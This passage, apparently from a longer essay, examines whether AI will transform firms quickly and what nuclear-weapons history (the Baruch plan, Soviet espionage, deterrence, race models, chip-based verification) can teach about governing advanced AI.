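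The two sides also disagree about whether a laboratory can make much progress without customers. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which researchers develop superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that systems improve through use in the world, so slow adoption also slows invention. Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. If the scenario is closer to the truth, the systems that eventually reach firms could be far better at redesigning work than any that firms have tried.

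The survey figures are evidence against the view that AI was already reorganising most firms by January 2026, but they can't settle the question, because they describe a period when AI was most commonly used to generate text. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the same objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and that this wouldn't show AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The 1909 forecaster's two curves support this point.

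Researchers could get better evidence by giving similar firms the same AI tools, letting agents plan and carry out changes to how half of the firms work, and comparing output per hour after a year. If the firms with agents did no better, the reply would be wrong about that generation of agents. Researchers could also measure how long firms that adopted AI in 2024, 2026 and 2028 take to show a first clear gain in productivity. If the reply is right, this lag will shrink as models improve. If the lag stayed the same while the models got much better, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that the obstacles lie outside the models.

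### When "AI is different" answers everything

The reply about redesign is useful because it identifies one cause of the delay and gives a reason why AI would remove it. But people can extend the reply to any obstacle by saying that a clever enough AI will persuade slow regulators, simulate experiments that take time, and win over wary customers. Each of these claims may be true of some possible system. However, if people define the system only as clever enough to get past any obstacle, no precedent or failure by an existing system could count against their argument.

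Someone who says AI is different should therefore name the obstacle, how AI removes it, and a result that would prove them wrong. For example, they could predict that agents will cut the time a bank takes to replace its accounting system from five years to one by 2029.

The same demand applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological" and tell readers not to doubt it because of a breakthrough announced tomorrow. A long chain of causes between a new capability and its effects could take two years or forty. But their forecast that it will take decades would fail if AI took part in most working hours by the early 2030s and productivity across the economy grew as fast as it did in American factories in the 1920s.

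People also tend to use the reply selectively. Someone might reject electricity as a precedent because AI can do intellectual work, then cite farming and the Industrial Revolution to predict an acceleration. But the same objection applies to those precedents, since neither the plough nor the steam engine could redesign a workplace, so this person is choosing precedents by the conclusion they support.

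## What can the history of nuclear weapons support about governing AI?

People looking for precedents for governing AI's gravest risks often choose the atomic bomb. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Others want an American Manhattan Project for AI, or a shared laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Critics reply that AI, unlike a bomb, is a general technology that private companies develop and sell around the world. How much this difference matters depends on what the comparison is used for.

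### What researchers use the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI. Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed their references. The review leaves out works that barely engage with a nuclear case, make no recommendation, or only propose that existing treaties cover AI weapons. The sample would therefore exclude a study that concluded nuclear history offers no advice about AI. The review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but not of how often it helps.

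The works cite much the same similarities and differences between nuclear technology and AI. Both came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter greatly to rival states and could cause harm on a global scale. But software is intangible and changes quickly, companies lead AI's development, and monitoring it is hard. There has also been no event like Hiroshima to produce agreement about AI's dangers.

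Hatz's main finding is that researchers use the comparison for several purposes that require much less similarity than copying a policy does. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a rivalry even where its conditions differ. Nuclear history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss. In 1946 the United States proposed giving up its bombs to international control, and that shows a government can consider such a step, regardless of how closely AI resembles nuclear technology. Using history this way is close to the generative analogies that suggest what to try, and the proposals it inspires still need their own justification.

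The third use is for warnings, where Hatz's finding holds only in part. Someone who considers an IAEA for AI and realises that inspectors can't weigh software as they weigh uranium learns from the difference between the two. But a warning that a policy will fail for AI because it failed for nuclear weapons requires the two cases to be as similar as a recommendation would, because whatever caused the first failure has to be present again.

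### Secrets that leaked

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives a warning that depends on AI development being like the bomb project. The United States hid its main bomb laboratory in the desert at Los Alamos, yet Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages about the work, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Ord concludes that even an AI developer as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. He therefore thinks safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of the work. If a developer waited until just before its AI reached general intelligence to work out how to control it, as some people have suggested, he thinks rivals would be so close behind that it would have almost no time to do so.

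Ord considers the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that it had unusual help. Many of its spies were communists who acted from conviction and were offended by offers of money. Ord replies that other convictions, such as a belief that technology should be open, could have the same effect on AI researchers.

A bigger gap in the argument is that a developer can keep its lead even after a rival learns its idea. The Soviets had the detailed description of the bomb by October 1945, but they did not test one until August 1949, four years after the Americans. They still had to find enough uranium and build reactors. A rival that steals an AI training method could be using it within weeks if it already has the chips, but might take years if it doesn't have enough. Testing the argument therefore requires measuring the time between a method's discovery in one laboratory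 and its use in a competitor's system. If leading developers regularly kept a useful method to themselves for several years, Ord's warning would be much weaker.

### The plan to give up the bomb

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed that a United Nations authority should own all the world's uranium mines and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would hand over its bombs and plants in stages. The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal that June, toughened it with terms that would remove the Security Council veto on nuclear matters, threaten violators with swift punishment and begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

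The Soviet Union responded by proposing that states destroy all atomic bombs within three months and keep the veto. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even if policymakers had been better informed and organised. They describe two obstacles that do not depend on the personalities involved. The first is that any handover in stages favours one side early on. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, secrecy about their research and about their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The second is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections of the Soviet Union thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also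 have shown them where to bomb it.

Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against relying on the outcome of this one episode, because a single large shock could have changed it. They recommend studying how people reasoned and reacted at each point. Historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, so the explanation of why Stalin refused is less secure than the explanation of why the Americans offered so little.

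Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues contrast Baruch's plan, which the Soviets saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance, with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. By then, each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained from keeping the bomb away from other countries. The two cases differ in too many ways to show why one failed and the other succeeded, but the contrast suggests that rivals won't sign an AI treaty that freezes one country's lead.

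The trade-off between transparency and security is the relation most likely to carry over from nuclear weapons to AI. An inspector who can see exactly what a data centre is training may also learn how to train it. But the severity of this trade-off depends on technology. If engineers built a device that confirmed how much computing a training run had used and revealed nothing else, and rival states accepted it, the comparison with 1946 would fail in this respect.

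### Deterring a rival's AI project

During the Cold War, neither superpower could attack the other without expecting devastating retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a similar form of deterrence for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They can start with covert interference and escalate to cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres. Because each state expects its rivals to respond this way, it doesn't try to dominate them.

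The two threats differ in timing. A nuclear-armed state retaliates after an attack, which nobody could overlook. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival's project succeeds, while it is still unclear what the project will produce. MAIM therefore depends much more than nuclear deterrence on what states can see of their rivals' activities.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that countries can see enough of each other's AI progress for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and find data centres, but a country that stockpiles chips may only be preparing a national cloud service. Progress can also come from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that cost much less than competing American models.

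False alarms could be dangerous, and a rough calculation shows how common they might be. Suppose a government watches 200 large computing projects abroad, two of which are attempts to build superintelligence. Its analysts recognise a real attempt 90% of the time and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless projects. They would flag about twelve projects, of which about ten would be harmless.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states need ways to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones, and argue that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that gives its author's views and not the institute's, calls this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a step it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect that step. It could threaten other targets instead, but that would be closer to blackmail.

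Hendrycks and colleagues also expect AI to help with verification in the far future, when development may need fewer chips. Arnold objects that these tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late. The 1946 plan had a similar weakness. It relied on a speculative way of treating uranium and plutonium so that they could fuel power stations but not explode, and the method never worked as hoped.

Deterrence also needs a clear threshold. Hendrycks has suggested setting it at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. In a post that the MIRI essay quotes, Hendrycks predicted that such a project would probably take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. The essay responds that this leaves almost no margin for error, and that AI takes over research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the threshold. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this objection. METR's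 staff had internal data and the company's cooperation, but their methods still gave very different estimates of how much progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have much less information.

The last condition is a response that a rival would believe in and fear. Developers can restore a sabotaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. If a project loses three months of every year to sabotage, it takes a third longer, but its owners still get the result. In the war games that the MIRI essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other and both carried on. A missile strike would do more damage, but a leader might hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed country over a computer program. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this problem by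 grading the responses and putting data centres far from cities.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to the debate, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the case that no superpower would passively let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn those threats into a stable arrangement. Their prediction about how states would behave is plausible, but the war games suggest that states can sabotage one another for years without deterring anyone. A government stopping or changing an AI project because it feared a rival's response would be evidence of deterrence.

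### A race in which the laggard gambles

Ideas from nuclear history can also be used in a formal model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) combines the security dilemma with economists' models of companies racing for a patent. In a security dilemma, a state arms for its own protection and thereby makes its rival feel less safe. In the patent race models, progress is uncertain and the winner takes the prize.

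In the model, two states try to be first to use a powerful technology. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and in every period it may move up a level by chance. Each then decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. A state that deploys can choose the most capable version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3 the technology is safe. A state gets a payoff of 0 if it wins, −1 if either side causes a disaster, and −e if its rival wins, where e is between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between them.

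A simplified case shows how a state that is behind should reason. Suppose it has one last chance to act before its rival wins. If it waits, it gets −e. If it deploys, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses. Deploying is better when

e(w + d) > d

With a 10% chance of disaster and a 30% chance of winning, the state gambles if e is above 0.25. If its chance of winning is only 2%, e has to be above 0.83. So a laggard is most reckless when it hates the thought of losing and still has a reasonable chance. In the full model, the same product of enmity and the chance that an attempt ends the race decides what happens, although the thresholds are different:

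| Enmity × chance that the laggard's attempt ends the race | What the laggard does | Effect of catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Low | waits, as the leader does, for a safe version | none, since nobody takes a risk |
| Medium | waits until it catches up | makes disaster more likely |
| High | gambles while it is behind | makes disaster less likely |

In the last row, catching up helps because the former laggard now understands the technology well enough to get the same performance more safely. Hatz's summary of the model mentions only one effect of how close the rivals are, the danger of closely matched competitors, which is the middle row.

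The other main result is that safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. If the risk is slightly higher, the laggard holds back. Researchers who cut the risk from 18% to just under 17% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. A much larger improvement would lower it. When enmity is high, states accept more risk anyway, so safety improvements are more likely to help.

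These results follow from the equations and don't depend on what happened in the Cold War. Applying them to the United States and China would require values for enmity, the chance of winning and the chance of disaster, and nobody can measure any of these well. The model is more useful for showing that a close race is dangerous only under certain conditions.

There is some evidence that people behave as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. The experiment supports the assumption about motives, but it can't show that unsafe AI development is faster, because the researchers wrote that into the rules.

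*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models what happens when states can see each other's capabilities. States that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut safety drastically to win. On balance, openness reduces the risk unless a small lead is very likely to bring victory, which is how Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence. The model leaves out sabotage, which MAIM relies on, so it doesn't refute their proposal, but it does mean that they can't assume visibility will calm a race.

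### What inspectors could count

Most of these ideas require a way to check what a rival is doing. For nuclear weapons, the check depends on material that is hard to make. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind the first uranium bomb needed. According to Ord, each such bomb took about ten tonnes of natural uranium, which contains some 70 kilograms of uranium-235. Separating it used about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, and plants on that scale are hard to hide.

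| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | enriched uranium or plutonium | advanced chips |
| Large site | enrichment plants and reactors | data centres |
| Finished product | a bomb, which needs new material for each copy | model weights, which anyone who has them can copy |
| Visible test | a nuclear explosion | none |

Chips are the most promising counterpart to uranium. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues favour controlling chips because, unlike data or algorithms, they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. They also point out that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Hatz also reviews work by Baker, who argues that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than verifying some nuclear ones, provided inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

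But counting chips doesn't reveal what they compute. Power stations typically use uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons use about 90%, so a sample shows which purpose it suits. The same chip, however, can train a dangerous model or run a customer-service chatbot. The MIRI essay proposes avoiding this problem by setting limits earlier, on advanced chip factories or on the amount of computing power in one place. States could monitor such limits more easily, but the limits would also delay useful AI, which MAIM is meant to allow.

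A limit on chips would also weaken as software improved. If efficiency doubles every year, work that needs 100,000 chips today will need only 12,500 in three years. Uranium enrichment became more efficient too. After the Second World War, small teams developed working centrifuges that were about fifty times as efficient as the wartime enrichment methods. The supply of ore was also hard to limit. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control. The nuclear case therefore shows that governments may have to keep changing what they measure, because a physical bottleneck may not last.

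Model weights have no close nuclear parallel. The weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model fit on a single hard drive, and a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. Running a large model for many users still takes many chips, so monitoring hardware would limit what the thief could do with the copy. A treaty based on chips would fail if a developer trained a system as capable as the best ones on too few chips for inspectors to notice.

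### Similar measures for different risks

Biology is another common source of rules for dangerous AI. David Manheim has argued that biological risk is a poor guide to AI risk, but concedes that the differences do not rule out similar measures. A virus harms people by infecting their bodies, a process doctors have studied for centuries, whereas an AI system could do harm through computer networks, markets or persuasion. Knowing how epidemics spread is therefore little help in forecasting how an AI disaster would unfold.

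A safety measure can still work in both fields if it works for the same reason. Several works in Hatz's review recommend practices from nuclear power and aviation, including reporting accidents and near misses. Engineers can't fix a fault they never hear about, whether they work at a software company, a reactor or a virus laboratory. People can also check whether reporting works for AI. If AI developers that shared reports of failures repeated those failures as often as developers that didn't share reports, the measure would not have carried over.
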